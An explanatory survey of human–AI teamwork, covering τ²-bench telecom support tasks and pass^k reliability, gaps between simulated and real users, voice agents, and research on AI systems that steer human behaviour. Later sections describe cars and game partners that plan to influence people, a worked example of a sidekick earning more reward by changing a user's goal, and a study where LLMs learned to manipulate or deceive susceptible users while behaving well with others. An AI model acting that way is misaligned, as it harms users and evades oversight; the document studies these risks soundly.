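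To know when to trust an adviser, people need to find out when it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 of the 74 had any condition that told participants the correct answers as they went along. When the AI gave explanations but participants got no such feedback, teams did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone. When participants got both, teams did 0.30 better, though the uncertainty range included zero. None of the studies had deliberately varied the feedback, so something else about them could explain the difference.

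The timing of advice matters too. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) presents a system that advises people only when advice is likely to help. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with this system than when they always received advice.

People can improve on an AI's results even when the AI is better at the task than they are. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. The AI did better than unaided people on every requirement, but people working with it generally did better than either alone. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, though they accepted some.

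Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, got a similar result with a method close to hand-and-brain chess. In a game about containing wildfires, an AI narrowed the list of possible actions and the human chose from those that remained. The system also learned how much choice to leave. In a study with 1,600 participants, people with this help did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the AI alone. Unlike a true adviser, the AI could rule actions out, so people couldn't entirely reject its good advice, but they could still use their own judgement to choose among the remaining actions.

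## Telephone support agents that must talk a user through a repair

A support agent helping someone whose phone has lost its signal can't do the repair alone, because the phone is in the customer's hand. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests language models in this position. The model acts as a support agent for a mobile phone company. It can look up and change the customer's account, but it can't see or touch the phone. The customer can operate the phone but can't see the account. Barres and colleagues call this arrangement dual control.

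In an earlier test, τ-bench, the customers of a shop and an airline could only talk. In the new telecom tasks, the sidekick has 13 tools, seven for reading company records and six for changing them. The customer has 30, half for checking the phone and half for changing its settings. The conversations are typed, and the language model GPT-4.1 plays the customer. At the end, a program checks the state of the phone, and the sidekick gets no credit for the conversation if there is still no signal.

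### One repair, turn by turn

In one published example, the customer's phone has shown "No Service" for hours. Airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose, but the sidekick has no information about either fault.

| What the sidekick does | What the phone shows the customer | What the customer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Asks who is calling, then looks up the account | | Name and phone number |
| Asks about airplane mode and signal bars | Airplane mode on, SIM card invalid, no signal | Airplane mode is on and there are no bars |
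| Asks the customer to turn airplane mode off | Airplane mode off, no signal | Still no signal |
| Asks the customer to check the SIM card | SIM card invalid or not recognised | The phone doesn't recognise the card |
| Asks the customer to take the card out and put it back | Full signal, 5G | The phone works |

The sidekick never sees the middle column, and the customer never sees the account record. In the second row, the phone already showed that the SIM card was invalid, but the customer answered only the question about airplane mode and signal bars, so the sidekick needed two more exchanges to find the other fault. In a second run, a model with control of the phone read the full status report and fixed both faults without sending a message.

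Some faults are on the company's side. If a traveller's line doesn't allow roaming, the sidekick has to enable it in the account before the phone can use a foreign network. The phone also has a data-roaming setting, so a repair may need one change from the sidekick and one from the traveller.

### The formal model

Barres and colleagues describe the task as a Dec-POMDP with messages. The state has three parts: the company's records, the phone, and a history of everything the two players have done and said. On each turn, one player either uses a tool or sends a message, and the state changes according to

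(s, a) → (s′, o),

where s′ is the new state and o is what the players observe. Only the player who uses a tool sees its result. If the sidekick sends a message m, the customer observes m and the history gets longer, but the records and the phone stay exactly as they were. Both players share a reward between 0 and 1, which depends in the telecom tasks on whether the phone passes the final checks.

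Because the simulated user's policy is fixed, the sidekick faces a POMDP in which the hidden state is the phone's condition. The sidekick knows the goal because the customer states it at the start.

The sidekick is a language model that receives the conversation so far and a manual of company rules and troubleshooting steps, and produces the next message or tool call. Unlike POMCoP, it doesn't calculate a belief or simulate possible futures. It also has no separate model of the human, so any expectations about how customers behave come from its general training.

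### How 15 groups of faults make 2,285 tasks

Each fault comes with three pieces of code. For airplane mode, one turns it on, one turns it off, and one checks that the phone has service. The researchers sorted the faults into 15 groups, putting faults that can't occur together, or that are alternatives, in the same group. A task combines at most one fault from each group. For example, a hypothetical group of two faults and a group of one would give (2 + 1) × (1 + 1) − 1 = 5 tasks. Adding 1 in each bracket allows for taking no fault from that group, and subtracting 1 at the end excludes the case where the phone has no faults.

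The real groups yield 2,285 tasks. A program confirms that the listed repairs solve each task and that the phone stays broken until the last repair. The researchers then chose 114 tasks with between two and nine faults each. The phone has no service in 29 of them, mobile data fails or is slow in 36, and the customer can't send picture messages in 49. The picture message tasks are the hardest, because the sidekick may have to restore service and data first. They need an average of six actions, compared with 2.3 for the no-service tasks.

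Each task also has one of three settings for the customer's persona, assigned at random. The "easy" customer is a 41-year-old office administrator who is patient and describes the result of every step. The "hard" customer is a 64-year-old retired librarian who is baffled by technical terms, volunteers nothing, and may worry that restarting the phone will delete family photos. In the third setting, the simulated user has no persona.

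### Reliability and pass^k

A company that uses a sidekick like this needs it to work for nearly every customer with a given problem, and an average success rate can hide how consistent it is. Barres and colleagues therefore report pass^k, the probability that a sidekick solves the same task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over the tasks. With c successes in n attempts at a task, the estimate is

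C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. They ran each task four times. If a sidekick succeeded three times, pass^1 for that task is 3 ÷ 4 = 75%. Four attempts make six pairs, and three of those pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 50%. In the same way, pass^3 is 25% and pass^4 is 0.

Suppose one sidekick always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving each task. Both have a pass^1 of 50%, but the first has a pass^4 of 50% and the second has a pass^4 of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about the same pass^1 on the telecom tasks as on the airline tasks, but its telecom score fell faster as k increased, so it was less consistent there.

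### The cost of guiding instead of acting

To find out how much harder the task is without control of the phone, Barres and colleagues gave two models every tool, including the customer's, and a written summary of the problem. The models then worked alone. The success rates are pass^1, and those in the middle column are approximate:

| Model | Alone, with every tool | Guiding the customer |
|---|---|---|
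| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 34% |
| o4-mini | 67% | 42% |

GPT-4.1 scored 18 percentage points lower when it had to work through the customer than when it worked alone, and o4-mini scored 25 points lower. This is the most direct measurement of how much a sidekick's performance drops when it can't control the human's actions, since the faults, the tools and the final check were the same in both conditions. But some of the drop occurred because the models working alone also started with a summary that included the test for success and had no simulated user to make mistakes.

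GPT-4.1 failed almost half of the tasks even when it controlled everything, so it often couldn't work out the correct actions. In a third condition, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini received the full list of correct actions but still had to get the customer to carry out some of them. Both did better than in the normal test, and o4-mini improved more.

Success also fell as repairs got longer. When guiding a customer, both models scored close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. Letting the models work alone raised success by 30 to 40 points on short tasks but by less than 20 on long ones, which they often failed even when working alone.

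The models tended to do better with the easy customer than with the hard one. Surprisingly, they did no better, and sometimes worse, with a simulated user who had no persona than with the hard customer. The personas were paired with different tasks, which may explain part of this.

Barres and colleagues also tried a more detailed manual with a workflow for each type of problem. It helped slightly, both when the models worked alone and when they guided the customer. But it lowered a model's score when the model already had the list of correct actions. The researchers suspect the extra instructions were confusing.

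### From 34% to 98%

The best model in the original test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 49% of the telecom tasks, but newer models score much higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives 98.0% for GPT-5.5 and 92.8% for GPT-5.4, with GPT-4.1 still playing the customer. Claude Opus 4.6 is first on LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* leaderboard with 99.3%.

The same leaderboard lists GPT-5.4 at 98.9%, six points higher than OpenAI's figure. OpenAI used the original prompts and said that other labs had adjusted theirs, which probably explains the difference here too. Gaps of a few points between the leading models therefore mean little.

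A sidekick that succeeds 98% of the time by guiding the user could gain at most two percentage points by operating the phone itself. On these tasks and with this simulated user, the drop in success that Barres and colleagues measured when the agent had to guide a user has almost disappeared.

The telecom tasks were the hardest of the three sets for GPT-4.1, which scored 74% on retail and 56% on airline tasks. They are now the easiest for at least one strong model, the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B, which scored 97.8% on telecom, 84.4% on retail and 81.5% on airline tasks, according to LLM Reference's *tau-bench* page.

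Test designers have responded with harder problems. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, replaced the telecom tasks in its index with a banking test from τ³-bench, the successor to τ²-bench. By September, it had replaced the banking test as well.

In the banking test by Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), the sidekick has to find the knowledge it needs during the conversation. It must search 698 documents for the right rules and procedures, according to the *𝜏³-Bench* announcement from Sierra, which builds customer-service agents and developed this family of tests. GPT-5.2, the best model at the March launch, solved about 25% of the tasks, and only 40% when it received exactly the documents it needed. By May, the best score had risen to 37.4%, according to Barres's *news* page. These low scores mainly reflect the difficulty of finding and applying a bank's rules,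 so they don't show that guiding a customer has become hard again.

Reliability is still a problem in other business tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) tested models on 507 workflows in areas such as retail, insurance and IT support. Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% success rate on a single attempt (pass^1) and a 47.5% rate of succeeding on all of 20 attempts at the same task (pass^20). If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%, so it must have solved nearly half of the tasks almost every time and been unreliable on others. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, had a pass^1 of 57.4%, only nine points lower, but a pass^20 of just 17.6%.

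### How far the simulated customer resembles a real one

All of the telecom scores depend on a program that plays the customer. It is instructed to use a tool only when the sidekick asks, to do one thing at a time, and never to invent a result. The simulated phone's settings determine whether the signal comes back, so the program also can't simply decide that a repair has worked.

Two annotators checked each of 50 telecom conversations for mistakes by the simulated user. They found errors in 16% of the conversations, and in 6% a critical error, one that made the task impossible to finish. In 50 retail conversations, the figures were 40% and 12%. The difference in total errors is unlikely to be chance, but the difference in critical errors could easily be, since there were only three in telecom and six in retail.

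GPT-5.5 scored 98% with the same model playing the customer, although no sidekick could score above 94% if 6% of conversations contained a critical error. The true rate may be lower than the small sample suggested, or better sidekicks may prevent some of the errors by giving clearer instructions. The annotators only looked at conversations in which the sidekick was GPT-4.1.

The errors in this count are mostly departures from the script or unnatural replies. A simulated user can follow its script perfectly and still be much easier to deal with than a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* by having 451 people play the customer in the 165 retail and airline tasks of the original τ-bench. The sidekick, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that the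 researchers tried as simulated users, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

The simulated users gave more information at once and complained less than people did. In a typical example, a simulated user opens with a full name, email address, order number and date, while a person just asks for help with a return and gives a first name. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. Again, more capable models weren't reliably more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one model's prompt to make it behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more realistic, but it resembled those people less overall.

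Simulated users can make a task look either easier or harder than it is with real people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks and grouped them by how often GPT-4o had solved them in five attempts with a simulated user. GPT-4o succeeded with only 39% of human participants in the United States on tasks it had solved 60% of the time in simulation, but with 31% on tasks it had never solved. Part of the second result may be a statistical effect, because GPT-4o had failed some of those tasks five times through bad luck and would have done better on new attempts even with a simulated user.

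Results also varied with the customer's dialect. GPT-4o succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap widened to 19 points. The simulated user was also a less accurate guide to results with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a company that tested only in simulation could fail to notice that its sidekick serves them worse.

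Neither study used the telecom tasks, so subtracting 14 points from 98% wouldn't reliably predict how GPT-5.5 would do with real phones. The telecom scores should carry over better in one respect, because there is less room to disagree about whether a phone has a signal than about whether a conversation succeeded. Zhou and colleagues found that people considered about 71% of the conversations τ-bench had marked as failures to be successful, and a third of those it had marked as successes to be partly successful at best.

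In another respect, the telecom tasks are less realistic than the shopping ones. When the sidekick asks the simulated user to reseat the SIM card, it calls a function that does so. A person has to find the tray, open it without a proper tool and put the card back the right way round. People also press the wrong button and misread the screen. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't explicitly model the gap between experts and novices. A score of 98% is good evidence that a model can work out the next step, but weak evidence that it can explain that step to someone who has never done it.

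Zhou and colleagues still suggest testing widely with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area to see whether the models rank in the same order.

### Spoken calls and inexperienced customers

People with a broken phone often call for help instead of typing. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, converted the same tasks to speech, with a simulated caller who can interrupt or talk to someone else in the room. In the realistic version, callers have various accents and there is background noise on a poor line. On the telecom tasks, the voice agents scored as follows:

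| Voice agent | Clear audio | Realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 58% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 21% |
| Google | 20% | 18% |

In text, GPT-5 solved 90% of these tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 34%. Voice calls often failed before any repair could begin, because the agent misheard the caller's name or email address, even when the caller spelled it out, and couldn't find the account. But among tasks that text models could solve and most voice agents failed even with clear audio, the most common mistakes were reasoning errors.

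A voice agent has to answer within about a second, while a text model can work through a problem before it replies. Later results fit this explanation. In Sierra's May 2026 update to *𝜏-voice*, the best score across all three areas with realistic audio was 67%, compared with about 85% for text. Most of the recent improvement came from a new xAI voice model that reasons before it speaks. Ray and colleagues note that their simulated caller is more patient than a real one, remembers everything and operates the phone instantly, so a real call would probably be harder.

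Purwar and Choudhary (2026), in *MM-tau-p²*, tested whether a sidekick does better when it knows how experienced the customer is. They used the easy and hard personas in text and speech, and in some runs told the sidekick which kind of customer it had. Two language models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, judged the conversations. When the sidekick had this information, its scores for recovering from misheard speech fell, and they fell further when GPT-5 was the judge.

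The sidekick nearly always asked for clarification when it needed to, but it also asked many questions whose answers were already clear from the conversation. A nervous customer would have to answer all of them. It did much worse at getting the customer's confirmation before steps that are hard to reverse, such as charges and plan changes, and both judges gave it low scores for this.

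## Deliberate and unintended influence on the human

A telephone support agent influences the customer openly, by asking them to take the next step. An AI can also get someone to act without asking, by changing the situation they face. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a self-driving car that plans in this way. The car isn't strictly a sidekick, because its reward covers only its own journey, but like a sidekick it controls only its own actions.

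### Planning through another driver's reactions

Self-driving cars traditionally predicted where other cars would go and planned to keep out of their way, which made them defensive. The new planner solves one problem inside another. For each plan u_R that the car might follow over the next few moments, it predicts the human's best response,

u_H*(u_R) = the response u_H that maximises R_H(u_R, u_H),

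and then chooses the plan that turns out best for the car once the human has responded:

u_R* = the plan u_R that maximises R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R)).

R_H and R_R are the total rewards of the human and the car over that period. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), gives the full method. The method estimates R_H from recordings of simulated driving by searching for the reward that best explains what the driver did. The car carries out the first step of its plan and then plans again.

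To improve a plan, the program has to calculate how much the human's response changes when the plan changes. In an invented example, a driver likes to travel at 30 miles per hour but also to match the speed of the car in front, so that R_H = −(u_H − 30)² − (u_H − u_R)², where u_H is the driver's speed and u_R is the speed of the car in front. R_H is highest when u_H is halfway between 30 and u_R. If the car in front slows from 30 to 20, the driver slows from 30 to 25, or half a mile per hour for each mile per hour the car slows. Real plans involve steering and many time steps, but the program can calculate the same kind of rate from the second derivatives of R_H.

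The method assumes that the driver correctly foresees the car's next few moves, takes them as given and doesn't try to influence the car. Sadigh defends this by arguing that people don't solve games in everyday traffic and that a full two-player game would take far too long to compute.

Sadigh then added a bonus to the car's reward for a particular effect on the other driver. The car merged in front of the driver when the bonus was for slowing them down. It straddled two lanes when the bonus was for moving them sideways, which left them only the third lane. It backed up slightly when the bonus was for getting them to cross an intersection first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres as signals. Ten people drove alongside the car in a simulator, and all the intended effects appeared when compared with a car that had no bonus (p < 0.001 in each case). The study measured whether drivers reacted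 as the car had planned, so it shows that the car influenced them but not that they were any better off.

The car can also use its movements to find out what kind of driver it has met. It adds to its reward

λ × (uncertainty before the human reacts − uncertainty afterwards),

where λ sets how much the information is worth. If the car's belief that the driver is paying attention goes from 50% to 90%, the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47. With this term, the car inches forward at an intersection, nudges into the next lane or brakes lightly in front of someone, because attentive and distracted people react differently. Eight people tried this in the simulator, sometimes while playing a game on a phone. The probing car identified both attentive and distracted drivers more accurately than one that only watched (p < 0.0001).

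Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) report in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* that probing also made the car more efficient. In one simulation, it helped the other driver too. The car made room to find out whether the driver wanted to merge, and the driver merged sooner, although the car was not rewarded for this. But probing can be dangerous. During the experiments for the thesis, the car sometimes got too close to the human's vehicle, and there were collisions in the simulator.

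As one remedy, *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) adds a penalty to the car's objective based on how much worse off the car's behaviour makes the other driver. The car can still influence people, but the penalty discourages it from doing so in ways that leave them worse off.

People also learn to resist a robot's influence. A driver who has braked for a merging car several times may start speeding up to keep it out. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) found that existing methods influenced people in the first few encounters but lost their effect as people adapted. Their own method also infers how a person adapts, which the robot cannot observe directly. In studies with 11 people and a drone, and 20 people and a simulated car, it kept its influence better over more than 25 encounters.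 They define influence as a change in the human's strategy that raises the robot's long-term reward, so whether the change is good for the human depends on what that reward contains.

### Steering a partner in the kitchen

Steering the human might seem harmless in a cooperative task, because the human and the AI share a reward. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained a sidekick to steer its partner in the game Overcooked. It learned entirely from recordings of pairs of people playing, without a simulator or live practice. None of the recordings showed a player successfully steering a partner in the new tasks the sidekick was given.

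In one kitchen, the researchers doubled the score for soups that the sidekick's partner delivered, and in another, for soups that contained only tomatoes. A partner who played by the old rules would do badly, so the sidekick had to change what the partner did.

The AI learned to influence its partner by combining parts of different recorded games. In one recording, a player changes plans and leaves a plate on the counter. In another, a player finds a plate close by and uses it to serve soup. Offline reinforcement learning estimates the value of an action from the value of the situation it leads to, which it can learn from any recording where that situation occurs. Suppose a delivery by the partner is worth 40 points, and people who find a plate beside them go on to deliver a soup half the time. Having a plate beside the partner is then worth about 20 points, and putting one there is worth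 the same, minus a small discount for delay. The method also lowers its estimates for actions that aren't in the recordings, because it can't try them to find out whether they fail.

A second version tried to change the partner's strategy as well as the next move. It estimates a hidden strategy z from the partner's behaviour and learns how its own action a in state s affects the next strategy z′, which has probability

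Pr(z′ | s, a, z).

For example, if the sidekick keeps blocking the way to the onions, the partner may decide to fetch only tomatoes. A sidekick that tracks z can then stop blocking, because the partner will keep fetching tomatoes.

According to Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game*, the first version got people to deliver soup by placing a dish next to the stove. The version that tracked strategy scored roughly 50% more points with human partners than the one that didn't. This comparison shows the benefit of modelling the partner's strategy, but not how either sidekick compares with a human partner.

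In these experiments, the sidekick has learned the new scoring while its partner may still be playing by the old one, which reverses the usual arrangement. Blocking the onions helps a partner who would choose tomatoes if they knew about the bonus. But a sidekick trained with the wrong scoring rule would steer people just as skilfully towards something they didn't want.

### Where a user's requirements come from

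Hong and colleagues' sidekick changes how people pursue a goal. Chatbots can also affect the goal itself, because people often start a conversation with only a rough idea of what they want. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) measured this in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* by breaking goals into requirements, the smallest conditions the finished work should meet. For a day in New York, one requirement might be a rest stop after lunch. A language model traced each requirement to the message that introduced it and to any earlier messages that prompted it. In manual checks, these judgements were more than 90% accurate.

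One study covered 638 conversations in which people used commercial chatbots for programming, data analysis, writing or planning. The chatbots did 11–26% of the work of shaping goals and 96–99% of the work of carrying them out. They rarely set the overall aim, but their share rose as the goals became more specific. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did.

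Chatbots also influenced requirements that users wrote themselves. In a random sample of 30 such requirements, 60% followed something the chatbot had produced, such as a draft that led the user to ask for a change.

In simulated conversations, the AI introduced 31% of requirements in the basic version and 70% when the simulated user gave only vague directions. An AI that had to send a message before using any tool introduced 43% of requirements, compared with 25% for one that could act silently, probably because the messages gave it a chance to propose plans. More requirements didn't lead to better work, and the correlation was almost exactly zero.

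Ten people then planned trips with a language model and looked at an analysis of their conversations. On a five-point scale, they lowered their ratings of their own contribution to carrying out the plan by 1.8 points. Their ratings of the AI's part in shaping the goal changed by 1.6 points on average, and the changes showed that some people had underestimated it and others had overestimated it. Nine said they had noticed something new about the collaboration. The group was small, and the scores on the screen may have swayed their second answers.

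These figures show where requirements came from, but not whether the AI changed what people wanted. Someone who accepts a rest stop after lunch may have wanted one all along without having thought of it, or may have just gone along with the suggestion. The conversation would look the same either way, so to tell which happened, researchers would have to find out what the person would have chosen without the suggestion, or whether they still wanted the rest stop later.

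### How an AI teammate affects the people around it

An AI can also change how people treat each other, even if nobody designed it to. Nixon, Choi and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, studied this in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026). According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), 33 groups of students had about 18 minutes to decide by text chat whether to send a rescue team after a stranded climber. In 16 groups, two students worked with an AI that played the part of a fellow student. The other 17 groups had three students each.

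The AI talked the most in all 16 of its groups, but its messages contained less new information than the students' did. The researchers used software to measure how much each person's messages picked up on what others had said, and how much others picked up on theirs:

| | Students with an AI teammate | Students in all-human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up on others' messages | 0.065 | 0.098 |
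| Having their own messages picked up | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Sense of belonging | 4.58 | 5.27 |

The first two differences were significant, while the difference in belonging was borderline. Students with an AI teammate also felt significantly less strongly that everyone had an equal voice. In the AI groups, students felt less valued the more the AI talked (r = −0.52). The researchers found no sign that the gap between the two kinds of group grew during the discussion, so it seems to have been there from the start.

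The researchers acknowledge that the AI groups had only two humans, which weakens the comparison. People may behave differently with one other person than with two, whatever the third member is. The study also had no groups with an unusually talkative human, so some of the effect may come from one member dominating the chat. If so, designers could reduce the effect by making the AI say less. A sidekick rewarded only for the group's decision would have no incentive to learn to do this.

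### When the goal itself can change

The standard theory does not model an AI that changes what someone wants, because the goal θ in an assistance game is fixed. The ghost-herding dog in CAPIR allowed for a player who switched targets, but only at a fixed rate that the dog couldn't affect. If the sidekick's actions can change θ, the model needs another term, Pr(θ′ | s, a, θ), which has the same form as the one for strategies in Overcooked. A sidekick rewarded for satisfying θ can then earn more reward by replacing a difficult goal with an easy one.

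Suppose someone wants to learn the guitar, and a sidekick can earn 4 points a week by helping. If the person wanted to watch videos instead, the sidekick could earn 9 points a week by supplying them. To someone who wants to play the guitar, the videos are worth only 1 point a week. Two weeks of nudging, which earn nothing, would change the person's goal from the guitar to videos. Over ten weeks, the totals are:

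| What the sidekick does | Scored by what the person wants at the time | Scored by what the person wanted at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Helps with the guitar | 40 | 40 |
| Nudges for two weeks, then supplies videos | 72 | 8 |

The sidekick isn't deceiving anyone about the result in the first column, because by then the person really wants the videos. A reward based on the true goal protects against a sidekick that merely wins approval, but not against this result.

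Scoring by the person's original goal removes the sidekick's incentive to change that goal, but it also penalises changes that people make for good reasons. If the person tried the guitar and disliked it, the sidekick would keep pushing lessons. Another option is to shorten the sidekick's planning horizon. Over three weeks, helping scores 12 points and nudging scores 9, so the sidekick helps. Over four weeks, helping scores 16 and nudging scores 18, so it nudges. But a short horizon wouldn't prevent a change of goal that raised the score immediately, and it would rule out help that takes a month to work.

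In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight ways of defining what an AI should aim for when people's preferences can change. Each either allowed influence that people might not want or made the AI too cautious to be useful. Sagheb and colleagues add that such models still assume people change according to fixed rules, whereas people may come to respond differently to the same influence.

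An AI that learns from ratings can influence the rating without changing θ. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive them. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving well with the rest, so a check of average behaviour could easily miss the problem. Further safety training and filtering by a second model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the users were simulated, the experiments show what behaviour this kind of training rewards, but not how often it would succeed on real people.

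### Where help becomes manipulation

Consent is an obvious test of whether influence is acceptable, but it can't cover effects that nobody foresees. The drone coach built by Wang and colleagues is meant to change its learners, who signed up for that, while the driver behind a merging car never agreed to be influenced. If the sidekick asks for consent afterwards, it has already influenced the person answering. People who planned trips with a language model had chosen to use it, yet most learned something about its part in the plan only from the analysis.

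Influence is easier to object to when it is visible, but visibility doesn't determine whether it is good for the person. Requiring visibility would rule out a chatbot that hides its reasons for a suggestion. It would still allow a car to block two lanes, which works because the driver sees it. It could also rule out leaving a plate beside a cook, who may welcome the plate without noticing that it is a nudge.

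A more demanding test is whether the person would endorse the influence after thinking it over with full information. One participant in Kim and colleagues' trip-planning study gave roughly this kind of endorsement, agreeing with the final plan despite not having made the small decisions in it. The test works well for suggestions that people would have come up with themselves, given time, but less well when the influence changes the standards they use to judge it. After two weeks of nudging, the would-be guitarist might sincerely approve of the switch to videos, even though they would have rejected it at the start. Someone has to decide which judgement counts, and a rule that always prefers the earlier one would wrongly class the ordinary changes in values that come with growing up as manipulation.

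The last test asks whether the person can still choose otherwise. Its advantage is that a sidekick can apply it without knowing what the person wants. The measure of human power that Heitzig and Potham proposed counts every possible goal, whichever one the person holds, so a sidekick gains nothing directly by changing the person's goal. But the measure also doesn't penalize a sidekick for changing the goal by accident. The person in the example still has a guitar and could learn to play it as easily as before, so the measure would register no harm even though the person no longer wants to learn.
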